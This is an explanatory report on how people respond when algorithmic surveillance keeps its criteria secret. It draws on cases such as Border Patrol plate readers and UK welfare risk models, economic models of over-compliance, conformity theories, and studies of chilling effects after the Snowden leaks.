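# How people behave under algorithmic surveillance whose criteria are secret

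## What is surveillance with undisclosed criteria?

Surveillance with undisclosed criteria is the monitoring of people by a system whose operators do not say what counts against a person. People may know that cameras or account logs record them, but they cannot find out which of their actions will bring a fine, a visit or a refusal. Police forces, welfare offices, border agencies, employers and online platforms run such systems, and computers now do much of the sorting.

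The US Border Patrol, for example, runs a network of number-plate cameras and an algorithm that picks out drivers by where they came from, where they were going and which road they took, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by CBS News, *Border Patrol quietly monitoring U.S. drivers*. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which detains and deports migrants, uses two scoring tools, the "Hurricane Score" and the "Risk Classification Assessment", to decide whether to release people and how to track them electronically. Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security* reports that the agency will not tell the person or their lawyer the results. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to rate requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, before paying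 them, according to its official register entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

### The terms

*Algorithmic surveillance* means the automated collection and analysis of data about people in order to score, flag or sanction them, as when a roadside camera reads a number plate and triggers a fine. *Dataveillance* is a related term for the continuous, automated collection and analysis of the digital traces people leave, by states or companies. Büchi, Festic and Latzer stress in *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* that this collection is "unspecific", meaning that it goes on without any suspicion or immediate purpose, just in case. Dataveillance can therefore run for years before anyone uses the stored data to score people.

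The *criteria* are the features and rules a system uses to flag, rank or penalise someone. Features are the facts that go in, and rules are how the system combines them. A person can know one without the other. A driver who has read the Associated Press report knows that rental cars, back roads and short trips to the border region can attract the Border Patrol's attention. The driver still does not know how many short trips are too many, or whether a rental car on a back road attracts more attention than either alone.

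*Opacity* means that the people being judged cannot find out the criteria, even if the operator or a regulator knows them.

A *chilling effect* occurs when people refrain from lawful conduct for fear of what may follow from being observed. Büchi and colleagues describe a case from the summer of 2020, when the US president suspended renewals of temporary work visas. A graduate student wrote on Twitter that they had wanted to comment on the order but held back because their own visa was coming up for renewal. Commenting was legal, but the government had not disclosed how it used applicants' online traces in visa decisions. The student's worry seems more plausible now, since the US government reportedly revoked or terminated thousands of student visas in 2025 under a monitoring policy called "Catch and Revoke", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and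 Revocations*. A court complaint posted in May 2026 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, alleges that federal agencies use AI to search noncitizens' social media for views the government dislikes (EFF 2026).

Under that definition, people are chilled only when they give up something lawful. A speed camera that makes drivers slow down to the limit does not chill them, because speeding is an offence, but drivers who stop visiting a cousin near the border because the trip might look odd have been chilled. The Border Patrol's known criteria consist largely of lawful acts of this sort, as do those of the policing platform in China's Xinjiang region. If the operator keeps such criteria secret, people cannot tell which lawful acts to avoid.

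Lawyers have usually used "chilling effect" in a narrower sense. In the conventional account, set out by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer in 1978, vague laws and the hazards of the legal process frighten people out of speech that the law protects. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney argues in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* that this account is incomplete, because people under threat also start to say and do what they think others expect of them. American courts have been sceptical of both accounts where surveillance is the cause. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed the plaintiffs' claimed harms as "self-inflicted injuries".

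### Four things a watched person may not know

A person under surveillance may not know whether anyone is watching, what the watcher records, what counts against them, or what the consequences will be. People tend to group these together as "secret surveillance", but an operator can hide any one of them and disclose the rest.

Under surveillance with undisclosed criteria, people know they are being assessed but not what counts against them. People who fill in a benefit form, for example, know that somebody will examine it but not which answers raise their secret risk score. By contrast, a driver approaching a signposted speed camera knows that it is there, that it measures speed and photographs plates, what the limit is, and roughly what the fine is. With an unmarked patrol car, the traffic code and the fines are the same, but the driver doesn't know whether the car behind belongs to the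 police.

| | Is anyone watching? | What do they record? | What counts against you? | What will follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signposted speed camera | Known | Known: speed and number plate | Known: the posted limit | Known: a fine |
| Unmarked patrol car | Unknown | Mostly known: what an officer can see | Known: the traffic code | Known: a stop, perhaps a fine |
| Secret risk score | Often known | Partly known | Unknown | Often unknown |

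Disclosure is a matter of degree. Even a signposted speed camera has a small undisclosed criterion if its operator sets it to ignore the first few miles an hour over the limit and keeps that margin secret.

Real cases are messier than the table. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026) describes the case of Grace Knowles, who was driving from New Orleans to Florida in September 2025 when an officer stopped her, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane. He then told her that a scan of her plate had shown suspicious travel patterns, and invited her into his car to look at the screen. She now knew that she was under observation and, in some detail, what the system had recorded, because she could see circles on a map of the United States and, behind them, photographs of her number plate. Her account doesn't explain what made the pattern suspicious. The officer did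 say that he had doubted her story because his software showed no sightings of her in New Orleans, which suggests that missing data can also count against a driver.

That is one driver's recollection, and Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against these programs. But a Texas jury recently sided with a man whose case looks similar. He sells oilfield supplies and had driven from Houston to Carrizo Springs and returned the next day. A federal intelligence centre reported the trip to local police as suspicious, and an officer pulled him over, claiming he had drifted across a lane line, which the officer later admitted was false.

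A driver who believes the pretext about the lane line will take more care with lane lines but has no reason to change route, because the driver does not know that the route mattered. Secret criteria can deter only people who suspect that they exist, so an operator who hides the whole system may alter behaviour less than one who announces it but keeps the criteria secret.

The watcher may also record far more than people guess. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* describes Border Patrol units that analyse financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop people not suspected of any particular crime. Someone who has noticed the roadside cameras would probably not guess that the Border Patrol also looks at financial activity.

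British welfare claimants are fairly typical in how little they can tell about what will happen if an algorithm flags them. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and with what results. The Department for Work and Pensions replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and gave no counts. Four weeks later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose which claims its staff should review, with staff making all the decisions. The two statements can both be true, but claimants whose files the model picks out still have little way of telling whether to expect a routine check, a delayed payment or something worse.

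### The panopticon and *The Trial*

The panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed in 1791, illustrates one of these kinds of ignorance, not knowing whether one is being watched. Its cells form a ring around a central tower, where a guard can see into every cell without being seen. Bentham expected prisoners to behave as if the guard were always watching, because they could never tell whether he was. The French philosopher Michel Foucault later used the design as a model of how modern institutions work in general, in which people who might be observed at any time end up supervising themselves, even when no one is watching.

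The scheme depends on the prisoners knowing the rules, a condition so obvious that accounts of the scheme seldom mention it. Prisoners don't know whether the guard is looking, but to behave as though he is, they must know what he would object to.

In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, nobody will reveal the charge against Josef K. He wakes to find officials in his room who tell him he is under arrest but do not know why. A court he cannot find has a file on him that he may not read. He spends the rest of the book trying to learn what he has done, and in the end two men seize him at night and kill him.

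The legal scholar Daniel Solove brought Kafka's *The Trial* into the study of privacy. In *Privacy and Power* (2001), he argued against describing every computer database as Big Brother, the all-seeing state of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Orwell's telescreens, much like the panopticon, harm people by inhibiting them. Solove thought that inhibition came mainly from the fear of human judgment, whereas the databases of 2001 held mostly dull facts that machines processed for marketers. He saw the harm of databases as powerlessness, because organisations used such files to decide who got a loan or a job while the people concerned could neither see the files nor respond to them.

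Solove went further in a later passage, reproduced in The Dish's *Kafka* (2011), where he wrote that problems of the Kafka kind "often do not result in inhibition". If he is right, secret criteria do not necessarily make people more timid. Penney, by contrast, counts uncertainty about the rules among the things that strengthen a chilling effect. Neither claim settles the matter. Solove's rests on a novel and a legal analysis rather than on observed behaviour, and one of its premises is out of date. In 2001 he called it a remote possibility that a person would ever review what the machines had gathered, but Border Patrol alerts now lead officers to stop cars.

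K.'s conduct suggests why the question is hard to answer by reasoning alone. He cannot correct his behaviour because he doesn't know what was wrong with it. Yet when the court invites him to a Sunday hearing without naming an hour, he hurries to be there by nine. A person who cannot learn the charge may become scrupulous about everything, or may decide that care is pointless and carry on as before.

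Most research has followed Bentham in focusing on whether people think they are being watched. Büchi and colleagues found only a handful of studies that tried to measure the chilling effects of dataveillance, and the best known of them examine what people did online after learning, or being reminded, that a government might be watching. These studies vary whether people think anyone is watching, but the criteria stay equally secret throughout, so the comparisons cannot show how much the secrecy contributed. This report is mainly about how people behave when they know they are being watched but do not know what counts against them.

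### Where opacity comes from

People under surveillance may not know the criteria because the operator conceals them, they are too complicated to state, or they change before anyone can learn them.

Deliberate secrecy is the easiest kind to recognise. The Border Patrol cites national security in declining to describe how it uses its plate readers. It has hidden the devices in traffic drums and barrels, and two people familiar with the program told the Associated Press that the agency tried to keep any mention of it out of court documents. The British welfare department instead cites the risk of *gaming*, which means changing what a system measures to get a better result without changing what the system is meant to detect. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that the department had blacked out its findings on how age, disability and nationality affect the fraud model because it said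 fraudsters could use them to manipulate it. This argument is stronger for some criteria than for others. Claimants can reword an answer on a form but cannot change their age, although an organised gang that applies under stolen identities could choose which ones to steal. The decision to disclose or withhold criteria could affect many payments, since the department put the number of advances in 2024 to 2025 at 1.4 million, worth £0.8 billion.

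Criteria can also be secret from some people but not others. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain, looked into complaints about the same model from claimants who had asked whether nationality or ethnic origin was a risk factor. The department agreed to discuss classified information with the watchdog, but the watchdog could not publish the detail, so the claimants were no better informed (IMA, 2026).

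Technical complexity can also keep criteria hidden, because the operator may have no simple rule to disclose. The advances model is a supervised classifier, which means that engineers don't write its rules by hand. They give a training program many past cases, each marked with its outcome, and the program adjusts numerical weights until the scores fit those outcomes as closely as possible. In more elaborate models of this type, the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's, depending on everything else in the file. An agency could publish every weight without helping its claimants understand their scores. Solove and Hartzog's *Kafka in the Age of AI* (2024) returns to the novel with systems like these in mind, and the officials who arrest K. without knowing the reason resemble a caseworker holding a score that nobody has explained. Some models are much easier to understand,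 such as a scorecard that adds points for ten listed facts.

Even a simple and honest rule is hard to learn if it changes often. An operator may retrain a model on newer cases, or alter a rule because people have begun to adapt to it, and what people had learned from experience then stops being true. A freelancing platform, for instance, can keep revising the hidden score it uses to rank workers, so that a worker who has spent months learning what clients and the software reward has to start again. Publishing the criteria once would not help that worker for long, because the platform would also have to announce each revision and make revisions rarely enough for people to catch up.

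## How could hidden criteria change what people do?

People who do not know where a limit lies may stay further inside it than it requires, which economists call *over-compliance*. Uncertainty can also make people bolder, and the same person may do either, depending on how much they stand to lose.

### Over-compliance and its opposite

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell modelled what people do when a court will decide only afterwards what the law required. For instance, a railway has to choose how much to spend on preventing sparks from its engines before it learns how much a judge considers reasonable. They published the model in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

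In a model of a railway that doesn't know how strict a court will be, the uncertainty can lead the railway to take either more care or less. The court may turn out to be lenient, and that chance weakens the railway's reason to take care. But every extra precaution also lowers the chance of having to pay anything, which gives it more reason to take care.

Suppose a person chooses how boldly to speak about a government, on a scale from 0 (silence) to 1 (everything they think). Speaking at level x is worth 10x to them, but they lose a fixed amount, L, if they exceed a limit. If they know the limit is 0.6, they can stop there, which is worth 6. Their best alternative is to say everything, which is worth 10 − L. That comes to 2 if L is 8 and 5 if L is 5. Both are less than 6, so the person stops at 0.6 either way.

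Now suppose the government hides the limit, and the person knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. They are safe up to 0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.9, the chance that they have crossed the limit is (x − 0.3)/0.6, so their expected payoff is 10x − L(x − 0.3)/0.6. Each further step of 0.1 adds 1 to their benefit and one sixth to their chance of losing L. If L is 8, the step adds 8/6, or about 1.33, to their expected loss. This is more than the benefit, so each step in this range lowers their expected payoff. If L is 5, the step adds only about 0.83, so each step raises their expected payoff. At 0.9 the person is certain to be over the limit, so the last step to 1 adds nothing to their expected loss.

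| Expected payoff from speaking at | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit known to be 0.6, L = 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Limit known to be 0.6, L = 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Limit hidden, L = 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Limit hidden, L = 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

So secrecy can silence people or embolden them. In this example, people switch between the two at a loss of 7, where retreating to 0.3 and going to 1 are both worth 3. A person who knows the limit respects it whenever the loss is above 4, so hiding the limit leads anyone who would lose between 4 and 7 to speak more, which backfires on a government that wants quiet. The same secret rule could quiet a foreign student who could lose a visa and leave a citizen with a secure job, who has less to lose, speaking more freely than a published rule would.

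The effect also depends on how wide the range of possible limits is. The person who would lose 5 gets 5 from going to 1. If the limit could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, they would retreat slightly, to 0.55, which is worth 5.5. If the range widens past 0.5 to 0.7, the safe point is worth less than 5, so they go to 1 and stop trying to respect the limit.

In the example, the penalty is the same however far someone crosses the line. Calfee and Craswell found that over-compliance depends on a penalty like this, which is already large for a slight breach. In their model, if the penalty starts at zero and grows with the size of the breach, uncertainty leads only to under-compliance. A platform's hiding of a mildly offensive post is closer to this graduated penalty than a consulate's revoking of a visa. Calfee and Craswell also found that risk aversion, a dislike of gambles even at known odds,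 strengthens over-compliance.

It is unclear which effect is more common in practice. The law article *Probabilistic Compliance* concludes that people tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty is lower, which would mean that secrecy usually emboldens them. But its analysis includes a market for legal advice, and nobody sells reliable advice on a secret score. *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (Feldman and Teichman, 2009) reports survey experiments in which several hundred students were less likely to comply with an unclear rule than with a clear but inconsistently enforced one, even though the expected penalty was the same. If that holds for surveillance, people may comply less when the criteria are secret than when they know the criteria but not whether they are being watched.

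Secrecy leaves the speaker worse off in either case. Hiding the limit cuts the payoff from 6 to 3 for the person who retreats and from 6 to 5 for the person who goes to 1. The second person looks uninhibited but now incurs the penalty. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* reaches a similar result for cases where larger breaches bring more enforcement or heavier sanctions. A study that counts only what people post would miss the second person's loss.

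### Unknown odds

The speaker in the example faces *risk*, because the odds are known: the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere in a stated range. Someone facing a secret score doesn't know the odds, which economists call *ambiguity*. Offered a prize for drawing a red ball, many people would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. This preference for known odds is called *ambiguity aversion*.

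Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, can make a bold speaker cautious. Suppose the government catches only some of the people who exceed its hidden limit, and a speaker who would lose 8 if caught guesses that it catches half of them. Going to 1 is then worth 10 − 4 = 6, while stopping at 0.3 is worth 3. But the speaker has no evidence that the government catches half. Someone with strong ambiguity aversion might plan for the worst case, in which the government catches everyone and going to 1 is worth only 2, and so stop at 0.3.

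Dislike of unknown odds leads people to the cautious choice only if that choice has a predictable result. A benefit claimant may not know whether a short answer on the form looks safer than a long one, or whether an unusually tidy application raises the score. Every way of filling in the form then carries unknown odds, and the only choice with a predictable result is not to apply. So the same dislike that makes a speaker quieter could make a claimant give up money they are entitled to. Not all laboratory subjects dislike unknown odds, and some take more chances when an experimenter hides the odds, as experiments described later in this report show.

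### How surveillance comes to mind

These calculations assume that people have the limit in mind when they decide what to say. But someone messaging a friend or looking up a symptom is usually not thinking about surveillance. Büchi and colleagues therefore start their model of chilling effects with *salience*, which is how aware a person is of surveillance at a given moment, as distinct from how much surveillance there is.

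Büchi and colleagues borrow the theory of planned behaviour from social psychology. It holds that people act on their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the act, what they think others approve of, and whether they feel able to do it. Büchi and colleagues expect surveillance to work mainly through attitude. A news story about a data scandal, or an advert that matches a private search too closely, gives people a stronger sense that someone is collecting their data. Bad consequences then come to mind more easily and seem more likely. Posting or searching starts to look like a worse idea, so people's intention to do it weakens and they do less of it.

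The effect usually fades. Interest in privacy after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about the US National Security Agency was short-lived. But Büchi and colleagues suspect that people do not quite return to where they started. If each scandal permanently lowers a society's level of free communication by 3 points on a scale of 100, three scandals bring it from 100 to 91, even though the effect of each one seems to fade. When scandals come close together, each one interrupts the recovery from the last.

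The permanent loss is the most speculative part of the model, a hypothesis loosely inspired by research on how emotional arousal carries over from one event to the next. People might just as easily get used to scandals and eventually barely react to them. The paper also predicts that the effect will differ between people. Non-citizens may be warier of criticising the government, and people who picture a human watcher are more susceptible than those who picture a machine.

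The model does not include what people know about the criteria, but this could affect both how much they cut back at first and how they recover. When surveillance comes to mind, people who know the criteria can tell that a search about tuberculosis is harmless, while others may drop anything that sounds alarming. If the criteria are published, people can also check which acts are safe and resume them. Otherwise they can only wait and see whether anything happens, and a long quiet spell may reassure them whether or not it should. So secrecy might deepen the first drop, while the later recovery would depend more on how often people hear of someone getting into trouble.

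### Doing what everyone else does

The speaker in the worked example knows that saying less is safer, but a driver near the Mexican border doesn't know whether appearing in fewer records is safer. The case of Grace Knowles suggested that a driver can attract suspicion by appearing in too few records as well as too many. If both extremes might be dangerous, the driver's best guess is to stay in the middle, which in practice means doing what most people do.

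Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, puts this kind of imitation at the centre of his theory. In his account, when people are unsure whether something they want to say or do is lawful or will attract attention, they do what others do, or what they believe others would do. He therefore treats a chilling effect as a form of conformity, with silence as only one possible outcome. *The Conforming Effect* (2015) had earlier used social psychology to argue that surveillance pushes people towards conformity.

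His classic evidence is a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. Sherif put people one at a time in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was still but appeared to drift in the dark, and people's estimates varied a good deal. When he put people in groups of three and had them answer aloud, the answers within each group grew closer. People kept to their group's figure when they went back to judging alone.

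Sherif's groups settled on an answer even though there was no right one to find. People under a secret score could likewise agree on a "safe" way to behave that has nothing to do with the criteria, and keep to it in private. But Sherif did not punish anyone for a wrong answer, so his experiment is evidence about how people resolve doubt and provides little evidence about fear. Penney also cites studies in which a picture of watching eyes makes people behave better, but acknowledges that later reviews cast doubt on the effect in some settings.

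Penney argues that people conform because others may know something they don't, and because they want to avoid disapproval. Both motives make sense under surveillance, since other drivers may have learned which roads bring trouble, and a person who acts like everyone else is less likely to stand out to an algorithm that looks for unusual patterns.

The *spiral of silence* is a better-known theory of the same kind. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in the 1970s that people constantly check whether their opinions match the majority's because they fear isolation. Those who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes the minority look smaller than it is and leads more of its members to fall silent. Penney treats this as one case of conformity, confined to opinions and driven by what other people will think. His own theory also covers searches, journeys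 and protests, and adds the threat of punishment by a government or a company.

In the spiral of silence, people need some idea of what the majority thinks. When the criteria are secret, they may have to infer the watcher's opinion from the majority's, which can be a poor guide. The student who kept quiet about the visa order in 2020 may well have had friends who agreed with the unsent comment. Conforming to those friends would have meant posting it, while conforming to what the student presumed the government wanted meant silence. Penney's theory does not by itself predict which norm a person will follow, and he accepts that conformity can produce more extreme speech where a group's norm is extreme.

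Penney's theory is also hard to apply to secrecy. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, he lists observation, uncertainty, personal threats, and power and authority as the factors that produce a chill, and he expects their effects to add up. Hiding the criteria raises uncertainty. But Penney also argues that threats chill more when they are specific and personal, and that rules influence people more when people are paying attention to them. An operator who hides the criteria cannot send someone a specific warning about them. A secret score may therefore chill people less than a letter listing which of their posts the police have read.

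### When the authority adapts as well

The theories so far treat the watcher as fixed, but Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, modelled a population and an authority that respond to each other. Each person has a level of dissent they would like to express, from 0 to 1, and chooses how much to express. Each person's *boldness* is how much they care about speaking as they wish compared with avoiding punishment.

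The authority has three settings. *Tolerance* is the level of dissent above which it punishes, *severity* is the size of the punishment, and *surveillance*, from 0 to 1, affects the chance that it notices what someone does. That chance is v + (1 − v)a, where v is surveillance and a is the dissent expressed, so stronger dissent is easier to notice. If surveillance is 0.5 and a person expresses dissent of 0.4, the authority notices with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

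The speaker in the worked example is a special case of this model when the limit is known. Desired dissent is 1, boldness is 10, surveillance is perfect, tolerance is 0.6, and severity is the loss of 8 or 5.

Daymude and colleagues first worked out each person's best choice when the punishment is the same for every breach. People whose desired dissent is within the tolerance express all of it. Of those who want to say more, some cut back to exactly the tolerated level, while defiant people say everything and accept the risk. Defiance is worthwhile only if a person's boldness exceeds the severity of the punishment divided by (1 − tolerance). For the speaker in the example, that threshold is 8/0.4 = 20 or 5/0.4 = 12.5, depending on the severity. Their boldness of 10 is below both, so they stopped at 0.6.

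The pattern reverses if the punishment grows with the breach and surveillance is imperfect. Suppose tolerance is 0.2, surveillance is 0.5, severity is 8 and boldness is 6. A person who wants to express 0.3 does so, because the authority may miss a small breach and will punish it lightly if it catches it. A person who wants to express 0.9 cuts back to 0.35, which is still over the limit. In this example, moderates defy the authority and radicals partly censor themselves.

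The authority wants little dissent but would also rather not punish people. Its ideal policy is to tolerate nothing, see everything and threaten a punishment so severe that nobody risks it. A real authority usually could not adopt that policy at once, so Daymude and colleagues simulated one that changes a single setting at random each round and keeps the change if the combined burden of dissent and punishment does not rise. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority began with a low tolerance it could not enforce, then raised it until it allowed all dissent. It then gradually lowered its tolerance while increasing surveillance and severity, and people gave up a small amount of dissent at each step to stay within the limit. By round 5,000 it had suppressed nearly all dissent. Daymude and colleagues compare this to Mao's Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, when the Chinese government invited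 criticism and then sent thousands of the critics to penal camps and labour exile. The comparison illustrates the model but does not test it.

Populations with higher average boldness kept speaking out much longer, and in simulations of 10,000 rounds the authority often failed to find a policy that silenced them. Forrest explains in Arizona State University's *When speaking out feels risky* that punishing a whole population at once is too great a burden for an authority.

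Daymude and colleagues assume in their model that each person knows the authority's tolerance, severity and surveillance, and the form the punishment takes. In an appendix they let people have estimates that may be wrong, and the formulas still hold. But each person has a single estimate and acts as if it were correct. Someone who believes the tolerance is 0.8 stops at 0.8, and may be punished unexpectedly if it is lower. Nobody holds back because they are unsure, so the model cannot show over-compliance, ambiguity aversion or the jump from 0.6 to 1 in the worked example.

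In the simulation, the authority wins by tightening its limit gradually, which works because people can follow the limit down. If it hid its tolerance, people might not notice the change, and it would have to punish them to enforce the new limit, which it is trying to avoid. But in the worked example, where the limit is hidden and the penalty is a severe loss of 8, people retreat to 0.3 when the government would have allowed them 0.6. A government that can threaten severe punishments may therefore gain from secrecy, but one that can impose only modest ones will probably do better by publishing its rules.

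### Rival predictions

People who cannot learn the criteria may also fall into *superstitious adjustment*, changing things that make no difference. The psychologist B. F. Skinner reported in 1948 that pigeons fed at fixed intervals, regardless of their behavior, began to repeat whatever they happened to be doing when the food arrived. Similarly, a driver whom the police stop in a rental car on a Tuesday might stop renting cars or avoid driving on Tuesdays. Unlike conformity, this adjustment is based on each person's own experience, so precautions would probably vary widely unless people compare experiences.

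*Withdrawal* means leaving the activity or the system altogether. Penney's book describes the case of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist. In August 2020, dozens of police officers surrounded his New York flat in an investigation that used facial recognition. He has since moderated his protesting, stayed away from social events and turned down what he called a "dream job". Ingram faced a visible and very personal threat, so his case is weak evidence about the effects of secrecy itself. But ambiguity aversion is a reason to expect people to withdraw from secret systems too, where they are able to leave.

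People may respond with resignation, carrying on as before while still expecting harm. Büchi and colleagues link resignation to people's inability to see or control how companies and governments use their data, and to the way this use slowly comes to seem normal.

| Prediction | What people do | What makes it likely | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-compliance | Stay well inside any plausible limit | A heavy penalty for any breach, and a known safe direction | Lawful acts near the suspected limit become rarer |
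| Risk-taking | Stop trying to respect the limit | A light or unlikely penalty, and a very wide range of possible limits | More breaches than under a published rule |
| Superstitious adjustment | Change things that do not count | Visible outcomes without explanations | Precautions that do not match the real criteria |
| Withdrawal | Leave the activity or system | Unpredictable results from every choice except leaving | Fewer participants, including people who would have passed |
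| Resignation | Carry on while expecting harm | No way to leave and no precaution that seems to help | Normal behaviour alongside continued worry |

Researchers cannot distinguish all of these using only records of behaviour. Resignation looks the same as the recovery that Büchi and colleagues describe, because in both cases people go back to posting as before. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask people whether they still expect trouble.

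Averages can also hide large changes. Suppose half of a population would lose 8 for exceeding the limit and the other half would lose 5. When they know the limit, everyone speaks at 0.6. When the government hides it, half drop to 0.3 and half rise to 1, for an average of 0.65. A researcher who compared only the averages would find almost no effect of secrecy, even though everyone had changed what they said.

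## Does surveillance change what people say and look up?

Reminding people of surveillance makes them say and look up slightly less. In recent experiments the drop was a few percentage points, much smaller than people predict for themselves in surveys. It is unclear how long the effect lasts.

### Searches and page views after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* began publishing secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained emails, chat logs and other files from nine companies, including Google. One slide named Wikipedia as a target. Because millions of people learned at about the same time that the government might see what they looked up, researchers could compare their behaviour before and after. Researchers call this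 a *natural experiment* because an outside event, rather than the researcher, makes the change.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google Trends, a public record of how popular search terms are, to track 282 terms in eleven countries. Independent raters had scored each term for sensitivity. Searches for certain sensitive terms fell by 5%, according to Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, though Tucker told Wittes (2014), in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, that there were many reasons to expect no change. StatsChat's *Who’s afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described tweets claiming that the result showed Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words as "a wild exaggeration". Searches in general kept growing, and those that might interest the government dipped slightly in the US but not in other countries.

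Penney points out several weaknesses in this evidence. The data stop in December 2013, so they cannot show a lasting effect. Google publishes only relative figures, on a scale from 0 to 100, so nobody can count the missing searches. The leaks reached everyone at once, so there was no true control group. People may also have made the same searches elsewhere, and there is some support for this. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, cites a finding by Rosso and colleagues that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, jumped in June 2013. People who switched search engines were avoiding surveillance but still looking things up.

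Penney's study used the raw counts of page views that Wikipedia publishes. He took terms such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack" from the "terrorism" list in the US Department of Homeland Security's guide to monitoring social media, and found 48 matching articles in English. People opened these articles more than 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little below the midpoint.

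The size of the drop depends on how one measures it. The 48 articles averaged about 2.78 million views a month before June 2013 and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of 19%. Because simple averages ignore trends, Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them at June 2013. This method, an *interrupted time series*, gave an immediate drop of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May.

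The article on Hamas distorted both trend lines. It usually got about 72,000 views a month, but it got 928,533 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel was fighting Hamas in Gaza. Without that article, the drop shrinks to 693,617 views, or 24%. English Wikipedia as a whole also lost 15% of its traffic over June 2013. Penney subtracts this from the 24% and concludes that about 10% remains, which is still twice the fall in Google searches. The subtraction is rough, because it assumes that articles on terrorism would otherwise have lost readers at the same rate as everything else. The largest figure was the one that reached the public. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, gives it as nearly 30%.

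According to the summary, traffic also fell further for the topics people had rated most sensitive. A general loss of readers would not produce that pattern, so it is probably the best sign that privacy worries played a part. But the Hamas article shows how strongly news can move these counts, and the leaks came in June 2013, two months after the Boston Marathon bombing. If the bombing sent readers to articles about terrorism, traffic was unusually high just before the leaks and would have fallen back anyway.

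The evidence conflicts on how long the effect lasted. Views of the 48 articles resumed their slow rise after the drop, but only if the Hamas article is counted. Without it, views had been rising by about 41,000 a month and then fell by about 26,000 a month until the data end, 14 months after the leaks. Penney takes this decline as a sign of a long-term and possibly permanent chill. But fear caused by a news story normally fades, and a steady decline for over a year could also mean that people were losing interest in terrorism. Penney reports that the computer scientist Sören Preibusch studied searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, from May 2013 to January 2014 and found changes that "faded quickly".

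Penney later became an unpaid expert witness for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, in its lawsuit against the NSA. He complains in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* that the courts dismissed the foundation's claims about chilling effects as too speculative.

Natural experiments do not always show an effect. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) aimed to reduce hate speech on social media, but critics of such laws expect them to discourage lawful speech too. According to Festic and colleagues, Maaß and colleagues (2024) compared more than 33,000 posts and 7 million comments on ten public Facebook pages of German parties and media outlets before and after the law took effect. The share of deleted comments rose slightly in the first two months, but the number and tone of comments showed no other sign of self-censorship. People who argue on a political party's public page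 may be unusually bold, so the result may not hold for quieter users. The effect could also be too small to detect among the other things that change the volume of comments. A study of Hong Kong's national security law, discussed in a later section, also found no direct effect on expression.

### Laboratory and online experiments

In a natural experiment, researchers see what people did but have to guess why. If they instead randomly choose whom to tell about surveillance, any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from that information.

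In 1975, the psychologists White and Zimbardo asked people to talk about legalising marijuana and told some of them that the police might see the recording. Those people argued for legalisation less often. This was probably the first study to use the name "chilling effects". It drew on two theories with opposite predictions. *Deindividuation* is the wish to disappear into the crowd. Being watched singles a person out, so people in a threatening setting should say less or blend in. *Reactance* is the urge to reassert a threatened freedom, which should make people speak up more.

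In a 2016 experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff examined how willing people were to voice opinions on Facebook that they thought were unpopular. Their willingness depended partly on whether they knew the government could be monitoring them and whether they thought the monitoring was necessary. In a later experiment with 540 Americans, she compared a cookie notice, which signals that a website is tracking visitors, with a notice about content moderation. Both notices provoked negative feelings, but only the cookie notice had a chilling effect. This is a little surprising, because moderation, unlike tracking, can get a comment deleted.

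Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught 500 Austrian students, most of them women, either facts about how companies collect data or practical ways to protect themselves. Neither lesson significantly changed their behaviour, and the students who learned the facts reported less of a chilling effect over time. This is relevant to operators who worry that explaining their surveillance will frighten people, but the students learned about data collection in general, not what a particular system would count against them.

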